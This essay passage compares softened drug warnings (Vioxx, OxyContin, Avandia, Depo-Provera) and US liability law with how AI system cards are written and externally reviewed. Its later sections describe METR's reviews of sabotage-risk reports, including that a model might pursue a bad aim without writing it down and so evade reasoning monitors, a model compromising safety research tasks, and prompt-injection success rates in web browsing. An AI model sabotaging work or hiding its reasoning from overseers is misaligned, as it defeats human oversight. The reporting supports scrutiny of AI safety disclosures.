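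The wording was also open to dispute. The detailed results were followed by statements that the significance of the cardiovascular findings was "unknown" and that nobody had performed studies designed to examine it. Readers could take "unknown" as a reason for caution or as a reason to carry on prescribing. The word was arguably accurate, and it was close to what Scolnick had written privately two years earlier, but the significance was unknown partly because Merck had not run the study he asked for. Gilhooley thinks the lack of studies should have been more prominent, because a reader could take it to mean that the danger might extend to other patients or lower doses.

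The label was also selective. Singh pointed out that it included the Alzheimer's trials, in which Vioxx and placebo patients had similar numbers of heart attacks, but did not mention that almost twice as many patients had died on Vioxx as on placebo. It also left out two smaller trials, 085 and 090, although an FDA reviewer thought their results followed the same pattern as VIGOR's. Small trials can mislead, and there may have been good reasons to leave them out. But the Alzheimer's trials were not designed to measure heart risk either, and Singh testified that Merck insisted on including them.

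### Vioxx: what doctors heard from the sales force

Companies have softened drug warnings most clearly outside the label. In *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*, Waxman (2005) reviewed more than 20,000 pages that Merck had given to a House committee. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, wrote this memo for his party's members before a hearing and was not neutral, but he quotes Merck's instructions to its sales force at length.

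In April 2000, a month after VIGOR ended, Merck gave its representatives a pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card to use when doctors asked about heart attacks. The card listed cardiovascular death rates of 0.1 on Vioxx and 0.8 on other anti-inflammatory painkillers, which made Vioxx look eight times safer. It left out VIGOR and used figures from trials done before approval, in which fewer than 300 patients had taken 50 mg a day for more than six months, compared with about 4,000 in VIGOR. It gave no death counts or statistical tests. An FDA reviewer told the committee's staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors such a comparison.

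In February 2001 the FDA's advisers voted that doctors should learn about the heart findings. The next day Merck sent its sales force a bulletin telling them, in capitals, not to start discussions about the advisers' meeting or VIGOR. If a doctor raised the subject, the representative was to explain that the study was not in the label, say "I cannot discuss the study with you", and then refer to the card. According to Waxman, the law allowed representatives to discuss safety evidence missing from a label.

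The delay helped the sales force. While Merck and the FDA argued about how the label should describe VIGOR, representatives could cite the trial's absence from the label as a reason not to discuss it. When the new label appeared, Merck told them to answer doctors' worries by emphasizing the word "unknown".

Merck made similar claims in public. In May 2001, after a critical article in The New York Times, it issued a press release saying it "confirms" the favorable cardiovascular safety of Vioxx. The FDA called this "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter that September. Gilmartin defended the company's marketing by pointing to trials with 28,000 patients in which Vioxx had looked no worse for the heart than placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. He also said the FDA had not required Merck to correct the release.

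The four questions lead to different judgments of the label and the marketing. The label included the main result and a statement of uncertainty, so the main objections are its lateness, its placement and the missing trials. Reasonable people could disagree about the placement and the missing trials. The card is much harder to defend. Merck knew the VIGOR result but chose older, weaker data that pointed the other way, and gave them to doctors who had asked about this danger. If Merck believed that naproxen explained the difference, its representatives could have shown doctors both the result and the explanation.

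### OxyContin: a reassuring sentence inside the label

The most misleading reassurance about Vioxx came from sales staff, but for OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, it was in the FDA-approved label.

OxyContin tablets release the opioid oxycodone slowly, over about 12 hours. The label that the FDA approved in December 1995 stated that this delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. The idea was plausible because people who misuse opioids often want a sudden high, and a tablet that releases the drug gradually should be less attractive to them. In a December 2003 report on OxyContin, Congress's audit office found that FDA officials had held this view at the time of approval.

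But Purdue had done no clinical studies to test the theory. The phrase "is believed" left out who believed the claim and on what grounds, so readers couldn't tell that it was untested. A careful reader could also find an obvious weakness in the theory elsewhere in the label. Patients had to swallow the tablets whole, because crushing or chewing them could release a dangerous dose all at once. Anyone who wanted a sudden high could therefore crush or chew the tablets. The auditors suggested that this instruction may even have shown people how to misuse the drug.

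People still dispute whether Purdue or Curtis Wright, the FDA's medical reviewer, wrote the sentence. Wright later went to work for Purdue, which has made many people suspicious of the approval. His job there is a good reason to examine his dealings with the company, but it does not show who wrote the sentence. Whoever wrote it, Purdue could quote the sentence from its label to doctors as the FDA's own view.

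Judged only by the evidence from 1995, the sentence might have been an honest guess shared by the company and the regulator, though a poor one to print without studies. Purdue's use of it is harder to excuse. In 2007 an affiliated company, Purdue Frederick, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin. It admitted that some supervisors and employees, with intent to defraud or mislead, had promoted the drug as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. They had told some doctors that the oxycodone was difficult to extract for injection, although the company's own study had shown that about two thirds of it could be recovered from a tablet.

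Purdue and the FDA removed the sentence in July 2001, after widespread reports of abuse, and added a boxed warning. The sentence had been in the label for more than five years, and during that time a doctor who distrusted Purdue's salespeople and checked the label would have found the same reassurance there.

This case also shows that the usual way of looking for softened warnings can miss them. Someone comparing the warnings in OxyContin's label with those of other strong opioids might have found nothing missing, because the label did warn about dependence and abuse. But another sentence in the label gave doctors a reason to think that warning applied less to this drug.

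### Avandia: evidence that never reached the regulator

The FDA had the VIGOR results within months, so it could at least argue with Merck about them. GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug Avandia is a case in which the regulator did not have the evidence.

In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data on Avandia to the FDA. According to the Justice Department, the company left data out of its reports between 2001 and 2007, including data from two studies it had undertaken because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart. The FDA's reviewers could not have asked for a warning based on results they had never seen, and comparing the company's draft labels with the final ones would not have revealed the omission.

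In 2007 the FDA added boxed warnings to Avandia about heart failure and a possible risk of heart attacks, and in 2010 it severely restricted the drug. Experts then re-examined a large trial and found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs. In 2013 the agency began to lift the restrictions but kept the warning about heart failure.

So the fear of heart attacks may have been largely mistaken. The company should still have sent the missing reports, because it had a duty to share the data whether or not they proved that Avandia was dangerous. How much harm a drug turns out to cause is therefore a poor test of whether its maker was honest about the evidence.

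### Why these cases give no rate

Cases like these can't be used to estimate how often companies soften their warnings. They became public because many people were harmed or feared that they had been, and because lawyers, prosecutors or members of Congress could then demand the files. A company would rarely face a hearing if it strengthened a warning as soon as it saw a problem, or if it toned down a warning about a minor side effect such as a rash.

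The House committee received Merck's files on Vioxx but none from Pfizer on the competing drugs, and Waxman acknowledged that he could not judge whether Merck's practices were better or worse than those of other firms. To estimate how often companies soften warnings, researchers would need the drafts, underlying data and correspondence for a random sample of labels, including those of drugs that never caused a scandal.

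## When the regulator refuses or removes a warning, and who is liable

Merck resisted the warning that the FDA wanted on Vioxx, whereas Pfizer asked to add a warning to its contraceptive injection, Depo-Provera, and the FDA refused. Thousands of women have since sued Pfizer for not warning them, and its main defense is that the FDA would not allow the warning.

### Depo-Provera: the evidence of a tumor risk

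Depo-Provera is an injection of a synthetic hormone, medroxyprogesterone acetate, that prevents pregnancy for three months. It has been sold in the United States as a contraceptive since 1992. The disputed risk is meningioma, a tumor in the lining of the brain. Meningiomas are usually benign but can press on the brain, and some patients need surgery.

The best-known evidence comes from France. In *Use of progestogens and the risk of intracranial meningioma* (2024), Roland, Neumann and colleagues used national health records to find 18,061 women who had surgery for a meningioma between 2009 and 2018. They matched each woman with five others of the same age from the same area. Nine of the women with tumors had received the injection in the previous year, compared with 11 of the 90,305 others.

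After accounting for three related hormones already known to cause these tumors, the researchers found that the odds of having used the injection were 5.55 times as high among women with tumors as among the others. Because meningiomas are rare, this means users were roughly five and a half times as likely as non-users to need the surgery.

The estimate is imprecise because the study included only 20 users. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.27 to 13.56, so the true increase could plausibly be twofold or thirteenfold, but there probably is some increase. *Hormonal contraceptives and the risk of meningioma*, which used Swedish registers, found almost the same odds ratio, 5.49, with a much narrower interval of 4.51 to 6.67. Both studies are observational, so women who choose the injection may differ from other women in ways that affect their risk, although those differences would have to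 be large to produce a ratio above five.

The risk to any one user is still small. Roland and colleagues put the incidence of meningioma in the United States at 9.5 cases per 100,000 people a year. Multiplying this by 5.55 gives about 53 cases a year per 100,000 users, or about 43 extra. The real number is probably lower, because meningiomas are rare before 35 and many contraceptive users are young.

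### Depo-Provera: a refusal and an approval

Pfizer says it learned in 2023 of the risk of meningioma, a type of brain tumor, from Depo-Provera. In February 2024 it asked the FDA to let it add a warning, according to NBC News' *FDA approves label change for Depo-Provera, adding brain tumor warning* (2025). The FDA refused that November, writing that "the findings of the available observational studies alone do not support" a warning. By then the European Medicines Agency had listed meningioma as a possible side effect of high doses of the drug's hormone, and Canada had put it in the "warnings and precautions" section of its label. Pfizer sent the FDA a revised request in June 2025, and the agency approved it on December 12.

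The whole process took 22 months. The FDA had Pfizer's requests for about 14 of those months, and Pfizer took the other seven or so to respond to the refusal. Doctors also waited 22 months for the new Vioxx label after the FDA received Merck's findings.

Pope McGlamry's *Pfizer Updates Depo-Provera Warning Labels Following Brain Tumor Reports* reproduces the wording of both versions. The firm represents women who are suing Pfizer, but it quotes court filings and the FDA's approval letter.

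| | Pfizer's first request | The approved warning |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Depo-Provera and several others with the same hormone, including lower-dose pills | Two versions of the injection |
| If a patient develops a meningioma | Stop the drug | Stop the drug |
| If a patient has had one before | Use caution | No instruction |
| Monitoring | No instruction | Watch for signs and symptoms |

The plaintiffs say the products in the first row explain the refusal. They argue that the evidence supported a warning about a high-dose injection, but Pfizer asked for one that also covered low-dose tablets, so the FDA had no choice but to refuse. Drugwatch's *Pfizer Ignored Depo-Provera Brain Tumor Risks for Decades, Plaintiffs Claim* (2025) quotes their brief as saying that the "FDA never rejected an adequate warning, because Pfizer never offered one". Pfizer replies in its motion, quoted in Drugwatch's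 *Depo-Provera Lawsuits Face Early Hurdle as Pfizer Looks to Knock Out Key* (2025), that the FDA "expressly barred" it from adding the warning that the plaintiffs say state law required.

The plaintiffs' account has some support. The refusal referred to products containing the hormone as a group, and the request that left out the pills succeeded. But the reason the FDA gave was the kind of evidence, not the range of products. Pfizer's second request could also cite more evidence, including the European decision and a US study, *The Association between Medroxyprogesterone Acetate Exposure and Meningioma* (Griffin, 2024), published a month before the refusal. So a narrower request might also have failed in 2024. Even if the first request was too broad, that doesn't show that Pfizer wanted it to fail, because a cautious company might well want the same warning on every product containing the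 hormone.

The FDA's part is harder to defend. If it thought the evidence was adequate for the injection but not for the pills, it could have told Pfizer so. It did invite Pfizer to resubmit and offered a meeting, so it did not mean the refusal to be final. But American women went without the warning for another 13 months, and Griffin's study, which helped support the second request, was observational like the others.

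### The two ways to get a warning wrong

A regulator can err by keeping a true warning off a drug's label, which leaves patients exposed to a danger they don't know about. It can also err by allowing a false or exaggerated warning, which can frighten patients away from a drug that would have helped them.

Even a true warning can do the second kind of harm. Suppose 100,000 women use the injection and a warning persuades 5,000 of them to switch to the pill. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 4% of women using the injection become pregnant in a year, compared with 7% of those on the pill. The switch would therefore lead to about 150 more unintended pregnancies a year, and would prevent perhaps two meningiomas among the women who switched. If they chose a hormonal intrauterine device instead, there would be fewer pregnancies, and Roland and colleagues found no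 excess of tumors with those devices. The warning's effect therefore depends largely on whether women learn about the alternatives, either from the warning itself or from a doctor who reads it.

This kind of arithmetic is a legitimate reason for a regulator to fear excessive warnings. Warnings are also hard to remove, since an official who deletes one will be blamed if the danger turns out to be real. But officials also have a selfish reason to approve warnings. A woman with a brain tumor can find out that the label didn't mention it and call a lawyer or a senator, but a woman who became pregnant after a needless warning put her off the injection will probably never connect the two. An agency that only wanted to protect itself would have approved Pfizer's first request, so it seems more likely that the FDA doubted the evidence.

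### Hormone therapy and acetaminophen: evidence or politics?

In 2025 the FDA set out to weaken one set of warnings and strengthen another. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., attended both announcements.

The weaker warnings were for menopausal hormone therapy, which treats hot flashes and other symptoms. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial, stopped its test of estrogen plus progestin early. The women on hormones had about eight more breast cancers a year per 10,000 women, as well as more strokes and blood clots. The FDA then required boxed warnings on estrogen products, including low-dose vaginal creams that put very little of the hormone into the blood. In November 2025 it asked companies to remove the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the box, but to keep a boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining on products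 that deliver estrogen alone to the whole body. It approved the first revised labels in February 2026.

At least part of this change had good scientific support. The women in the trial were 63 on average, while most women who start hormones are about a decade younger, and later analyses by age found a better balance of benefits and risks in the younger group. Gynecologists had also asked the FDA for years to remove the boxed warning from vaginal estrogen. Critics objected more to the process. The FDA had relied on a panel of invited experts, most of whom already favored the treatment, instead of convening a formal advisory committee. Officials also claimed that starting hormones early could cut heart disease by up to half, which randomized trials have not established. The change for vaginal products looks like an overdue correction. For pills and patches, the evidence supports telling younger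 and older women different things.

The stronger warning was for acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol. On September 22, 2025, President Trump told pregnant women not to take it because of a possible link to autism. The FDA announced the same day that it was starting to change the label. In its letter to doctors, the agency was much more careful than Trump, acknowledging that "a causal relationship has not been established" and that some studies had contrary findings.

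Supporters of the change could cite a 2025 review by Diddier Prada and colleagues, in which 27 of 46 studies linked acetaminophen use in pregnancy to autism, attention deficit disorder or similar conditions in the child. They could also argue that a precaution is worthwhile when so many pregnant women take the drug. The best evidence against a link is a 2024 study of about 2.5 million Swedish children by Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues. Children whose mothers had used acetaminophen were 5% more likely to have an autism diagnosis, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings, which suggests that something else about the families explained it. Warning women off the drug also carries a medical risk, because a high fever can harm a pregnancy and common alternatives such as ibuprofen are unsafe in its later months.

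One way to check whether politics influenced a warning decision is to compare the standards the agency applied to different drugs. In November 2024 the FDA told Pfizer that observational studies alone could not support a warning, although the best-known one had an odds ratio above five. Less than 11 months later, under a new administration, it began a label change for acetaminophen based on observational evidence of a far weaker association. One could defend both decisions, for example by arguing that a small risk to millions of children matters more than a larger risk of a rare, usually benign tumor. But the FDA didn't make that argument in its letter to doctors, and the president's advice went well beyond the letter. The acetaminophen change therefore looks more political than the hormone therapy one, though in both cases what officials said in public was less reliable than what the agency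 wrote.

### Wyeth v. Levine: approval is not a defense

When the regulator is wrong about a warning and patients are harmed, someone has to bear the cost. American patients who sue over a missing warning usually rely on state law, but federal law can block their claims, which is called preemption. Drug companies mostly argue that a state can't fairly punish them for leaving out a warning that federal law forbade them to add. The Supreme Court set the limits of this argument in three cases.

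In 2000 Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and received Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. A physician assistant injected it directly instead of using a drip. Some of the drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label described this danger but contained no instruction to avoid direct injection. A jury awarded Levine about $7 million, and Wyeth appealed, arguing that it had used the FDA-approved label.

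The Supreme Court ruled for Levine in 2009, six to three. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning before the FDA reviewed the change, so it remained responsible for the label. To block the claim, Wyeth needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the change, a standard the Third Circuit applied to Merck in 2017.

This gives a company a strong reason to propose a warning when it learns of a danger. If the FDA agrees, doctors get the warning, and if it refuses, the company gains a defense. But a proposal can reduce sales, and it gives patients already harmed a document showing that the company saw a problem. A company that thinks nobody else will discover the danger may still prefer to keep quiet.

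### PLIVA v. Mensing: the exception for generics

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that is often permanent. They argued that the labels understated the risk of long-term use.

In PLIVA v. Mensing (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four against patients who had sued generic drug manufacturers over inadequate warnings. Federal law requires a generic drug to have the same label as the brand-name version, so the manufacturers could not strengthen the warning on their own. They could have asked the FDA to change the label for all manufacturers, but the majority held that this option did not make them liable, because the outcome would have depended on the agency.

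As a result, a patient's right to sue can depend on whether the pharmacist hands over the brand-name drug or the generic. Liability gives generic manufacturers almost no reason to look for new dangers or propose warnings about them, even though generics account for about nine in ten American prescriptions. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting these companies update their own labels, but it withdrew the plan in 2018. The rule also affects the Depo-Provera lawsuits. Tavrn, a legal technology company, notes that the generic sellers have a much stronger preemption defense than Pfizer, and that in 2025 the women's lawyers were close to dropping their claims against three of the companies they had sued.

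### Merck v. Albrecht: what counts as a refusal

The third case is the most like Depo-Provera. Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax slows the breakdown of bone, and doctors began to report that some long-term users had broken a thighbone with little or no force. In 2008 Merck asked the FDA to approve a precaution that referred to "stress fractures". The agency let Merck list the thighbone fractures among the adverse reactions but rejected the precaution, saying that stress fractures might not be clearly related to the unusual breaks in the reports. After a task force examined those breaks in 2010, the FDA required a warning about them.

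Merck took the FDA's letter to mean that the evidence was too weak for any such warning, but the patients thought the FDA was objecting that Merck had described the wrong injury, because a stress fracture is usually a minor crack and their thighbones had snapped. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, Merck's lawyer replied that if the patients were right, the FDA had known of a serious danger and ignored it because it disliked Merck's phrasing. That is a fair point, since the FDA could have corrected the wording if it believed the danger was real.

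In 2019 the Court left the dispute over the letter undecided, but held that judges, not juries, should resolve such questions. It also set a two-part test. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, the company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA told the company it would not approve that warning.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the test in 2024 and ruled against Merck. According to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*, the court found the letter ambiguous and held that in a close case it had to choose the reading that lets patients sue. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business group, complained that a refusal now protects a company only if it can't be read any other way. *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption*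 (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Merck's appeal in June 2025, which let 1,046 cases continue.

Albrecht gives companies a reason to send the FDA all their evidence and ask for a clear answer. On its own, it might also tempt a company to ask for a warning it expects the agency to reject, which is roughly what the women accuse Pfizer of doing. The Third Circuit's ruling makes that tactic less useful, because a company whose badly written warning is refused may still face claims that it should have proposed a better one.

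### Where the law stands now

The federal judge in charge of the cases, M. Casey Rodgers, had still not ruled on Pfizer's preemption defense in August 2026. She first decided to wait for the FDA, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Case Management Order No. 7* (2025) explains. After the agency approved the warning in December 2025, she asked both sides how the approval affected the defense.

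Kartal Allen (2025), in *FDA approves meningioma label warning on Pfizer's contraceptive injection*, quotes a plaintiffs' lawyer who thinks the approval should defeat the defense because it shows a warning was possible. But the FDA approved the warning in December 2025, when it had more evidence. Pfizer can argue that if the FDA found the evidence too weak in 2024, it is unlikely to have accepted less evidence in 2014. The women answer that there was so little evidence because Pfizer refused to study the risk.

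A settlement has made the ruling less urgent. The two sides announced it in June 2026, when more than 6,000 cases were pending, and estimate that about 80% of the women in the federal litigation will be eligible, according to the court's *Case Management Order No. 12* (2026). Pfizer admitted no fault. The judge still has to rule on the cases of women who are ineligible or opt out.

Companies sometimes win these arguments. Another Dechert summary reports that in March 2025 a court in North Carolina accepted Merck's preemption defense in lawsuits over the vaccine Gardasil. Makers of some other products have stronger protection. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* describes a June 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that patients could not sue over a missing cancer warning on a weedkiller. The Environmental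 Protection Agency had approved the label without one, and the pesticide statute expressly bars states from adding requirements. The law on prescription drugs has no such clause, so approval of the label alone does not protect a drug company. Some AI developers already face lawsuits over their products' advice, but no agency approves or refuses their warnings, so they cannot yet use Pfizer's defense.

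### Do lawsuits improve warnings?

The majority in Wyeth v. Levine gave a practical reason for letting patients sue. The FDA monitors thousands of drugs with limited staff, and companies know more about their drugs than it does, especially after approval. Lawsuits can "uncover unknown drug hazards" and give companies a reason to disclose them. Lawyers can find internal documents such as Scolnick's e-mails about Vioxx, which jurors saw in court. In the Depo-Provera litigation, Pfizer and its affiliates have handed over more than ten million pages, according to the court's *Case Management Order No. 14* (2026). An FDA reviewer negotiating a label would not normally see the company's internal e-mails about it.

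The drug industry replies that juries are bad at deciding what a label should say. They see one injured patient and not the many whom the drug helped, and in hindsight adding a sentence to the label always seems a small burden. A company that fears such juries may warn of every possible risk. PhRMA, the industry's trade group, argued in Levine's case that lawsuits can drive useful drugs off the market. It also predicted that companies would flood the FDA with requests for new warnings if only an express refusal protected them. PhRMA (2025) repeated that concern when it supported Merck's last appeal over Fosamax.

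The industry is probably right about how juries see a case, but companies can't warn of everything, because the FDA can reject a warning that lacks evidence, as it did with Pfizer's. The danger of excessive warnings is greatest where no one checks the evidence for them. The industry's argument also applies mostly to letting juries judge the wording, and is much weaker against making companies produce their documents.

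But lawsuits are a slow and unreliable way to get those documents. They start after people have been hurt, and lawyers take the cases that are likely to pay. A settlement can also keep the evidence from the public. The women's lawyers can use Pfizer's ten million pages if they have agreed to the court's terms, subject to confidentiality orders. But the settlement agreement is confidential, and the judge canceled the first trial, which was due to start in December 2026.

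## How AI system cards are written and checked, and whether they have been softened

Lawyers suing Merck and Pfizer have read the companies' internal files, but outsiders have no similar record of how a system card was written. Most of what they know comes from the developers, from a few external reviewers who have seen unpublished material, and from readers who noticed changes in the text.

### How a developer makes a system card

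Anthropic describes its process in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that it released in June 2026. The company ran most of the tests itself and tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training. Some tests used a copy without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what the model can do. For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, specialists wrote up the findings and colleagues commented on them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer then decided how the results changed the company's risk assessment.

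Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the test scores and send them to a central team for publication.

Before release, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and the security firm Gray Swan tested versions of Mythos 5, and Anthropic says external testers' results contribute to its launch decisions. Journalists sometimes receive a draft of the announcement, as Fortune did before the launch of GPT-6 Astra. But because the testers mainly see the model and the journalists mainly see the text, neither group is well placed to compare the text with all the evidence behind it.

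Anthropic had an earlier AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, check one part of the Fable 5 card. Staff showed it a near-final draft of the section on alignment, which covers problems such as deceiving users or evading restrictions, and let it read many of the internal Slack channels where they had discussed the findings. They asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns.

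The model replied that the draft was fair and included every substantive concern it had found. It added that Anthropic had kept some details vague for competitive reasons and had not explained the decisions behind some of the ways Mythos 5 was worse than its predecessor. Anthropic published this opinion and commented that its tone was perhaps slightly warmer than the model's own list of possible concerns merited. The list does not appear next to the opinion.

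Comparing the text with the internal record is a good idea that other developers could copy. But the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, and Anthropic wrote its instructions and chose what it could read. The model also mistook the assessment it was reviewing for one of itself. Anthropic had to tell it to avoid its earlier reviews, because otherwise it found them and wrote something very similar. It's hard to put much weight on a favorable verdict from such a reviewer, although an unfavorable one would have been worth taking seriously.

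### Testing a model and reviewing an argument

Some external reviewers test the model, for example by giving it 100 chances to deceive a user and counting how often it does. Others read the developer's argument and check whether the evidence supports it. If the model deceives the user three times and the developer calls the risk "low", the tester has established the number, but somebody still has to judge whether "low" is a fair description.

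METR has done both jobs. In its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, it only tested models, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says this work was not an audit. METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. If OpenAI had described the results too favorably, METR could not have corrected the description in public. METR also never had access to the final version of GPT-4, and couldn't give the model extra training to see what else it might learn to do.

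In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe. The report argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which customers were already using. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the report's full text, a draft of its own internal review and unpublished test data. METR then questioned staff in writing and in interviews, including about whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

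Anthropic planned to redact parts of the public version and asked METR to comment on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic wanted to hide, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had weighed them reasonably against the public interest, and whether any redacted passage affected the points on which METR disagreed. It found the redactions small and justified. Most concerned how Anthropic trains its models, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.

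METR asked for more to be disclosed about one redacted passage, which explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. The published report now says that METR, an outside organization, saw an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the newer model, but readers still can't see the estimate.

The review also seems to have improved the text. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says the published report addressed many of its objections. This exchange of drafts and objections is probably the closest thing in AI documentation to the negotiation over a drug label, although METR had no power to keep the models off the market.

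METR agreed that the overall risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident in places. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might be able to act on a bad aim without spelling it out, so monitoring its written reasoning could miss the problem. A tester who only ran the model might never have had reason to object to Anthropic's reassuring claim.

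METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it acknowledged that a determined developer could have gamed the process. An FDA reviewer can rerun a drug company's analysis using data on individual patients, whereas METR saw samples and summaries that Anthropic chose to share or agreed to provide.

The reviews continued in 2026. For a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR reviewed both the February 11 version and a revised March 3 version, published both reviews, and explained how they differed. It did the same for part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covers the company's models as a group. For the Risk Report, METR (2026) recommended reading the original review because it concerns the version METR first received. METR also said it would publish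 another review if changes to Anthropic's public text affected its opinion.

Publishing both reviews lets readers see what an outsider objected to before the developer revised its text. The FDA usually keeps that information confidential when it negotiates over the label of an approved drug.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several companies, none of which had a right to approve the report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. It also warns that the project was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

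| Work | What METR examined | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | The models | The developers |
| Certain later evaluations | The models | The developers had to approve METR's reports |
| Review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | The argument | Anthropic and METR both released the review, but METR could not publish the answers to its checklist |
| Reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports | The argument | METR published its reviews, while Anthropic decided what to redact from its own reports |
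| 2026 report on several companies | Risks from the companies' own use of AI | METR |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety framework. At that stage Anthropic had chosen to invite METR to take part, and it could choose not to do so again.

These reviews also cover only catastrophic risks, so they don't help a patient who wants to know how often a chatbot gets a dose wrong. They tend to arrive late, whereas the FDA finishes its review of a label before anyone can buy the drug. METR published its review of part of the February 2026 report on May 8, and its two reviews of sections of the August report on October 20 and November 5.

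### What the studies of completeness measure

Researchers who can't see the evidence behind a card can still check which topics it covers. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels.

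This variety makes omissions hard to spot. A drug label has fixed sections, so a doctor would notice if the contraindications were missing. But if a model card has no "limitations" section, a reader can't tell whether the developer left the subject out or covered it under another heading.

Mamirov and colleagues also built a scoring system with 8 sections and 23 subsections. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the marks and critical risks for 20%. Several AI models are used to find the relevant text and produce a consensus score. The method is easy to repeat, but it measures whether the developer covered a topic, not whether the coverage was fair. Vioxx's 2002 label would probably have scored well on heart attacks, since it reported the main trial and its results.

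Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has a similar limitation. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the effects of their products, so a company that warns users properly can still score badly for not disclosing its training data, and one that warns them poorly can score well. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies, which may explain part of the drop.

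Comparing a card's summary with its details is a more useful check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, does this for the Fable 5 card and also compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best scores because the tests depended on Anthropic's private methods or on settings that customers can't use. They thought Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about how its models compared with others and about whether the model had seen test answers during training.

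Their more serious complaint is that the card has a reassuring headline but gives little prominence to several declines in safety. For example, the AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as earlier versions to compromise safety research tasks, but the executive summary omits this figure. The complaint is only partly fair, because the summary does mention that the model had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm.

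Another case in the card supports Simula's complaint. In an attack called prompt injection, hidden instructions in a web page or e-mail trick a model into, say, forwarding private files. In its summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "broadly" comparable to its two predecessors at resisting attacks of this general kind, and cites tests on coding and on operating a computer. The web browsing results are on page 97. With the safeguards in use at the time, 6.5% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

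Without safeguards, Mythos 5 did fall between the other two models, so the summary is defensible as a description of the model alone. Anthropic had also developed better safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, and it planned to introduce them. But a deployer building a browsing assistant needed to know the 6.5% figure and would not have learned it from the summary, so the figure was at least poorly placed.

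### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point out that the company had publicly promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish such a report for every major new model more powerful than the existing best. It made related promises to the G7 that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

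Google told Fortune on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published a card. It did not answer when Fortune asked whether it had given the model to British or American government testers. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

Google says the tests were finished when people began using the model, so the delay wasn't due to missing evidence. The delay broke a promise, but it softened a warning only if Google had something to warn about. If the tests had found that Gemini often gave dangerous medical advice, for example, three weeks of silence would have softened the warning, as the months of argument over Vioxx's label did. If they had found nothing new, users lost very little. The public evidence shows only that Google was late, and its dated test results would be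 needed to show that it also softened a warning.

Other developers have also published system cards late. Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI published the card for Deep Research weeks after first releasing the product.

### Fable 5: a safeguard missing from the announcement

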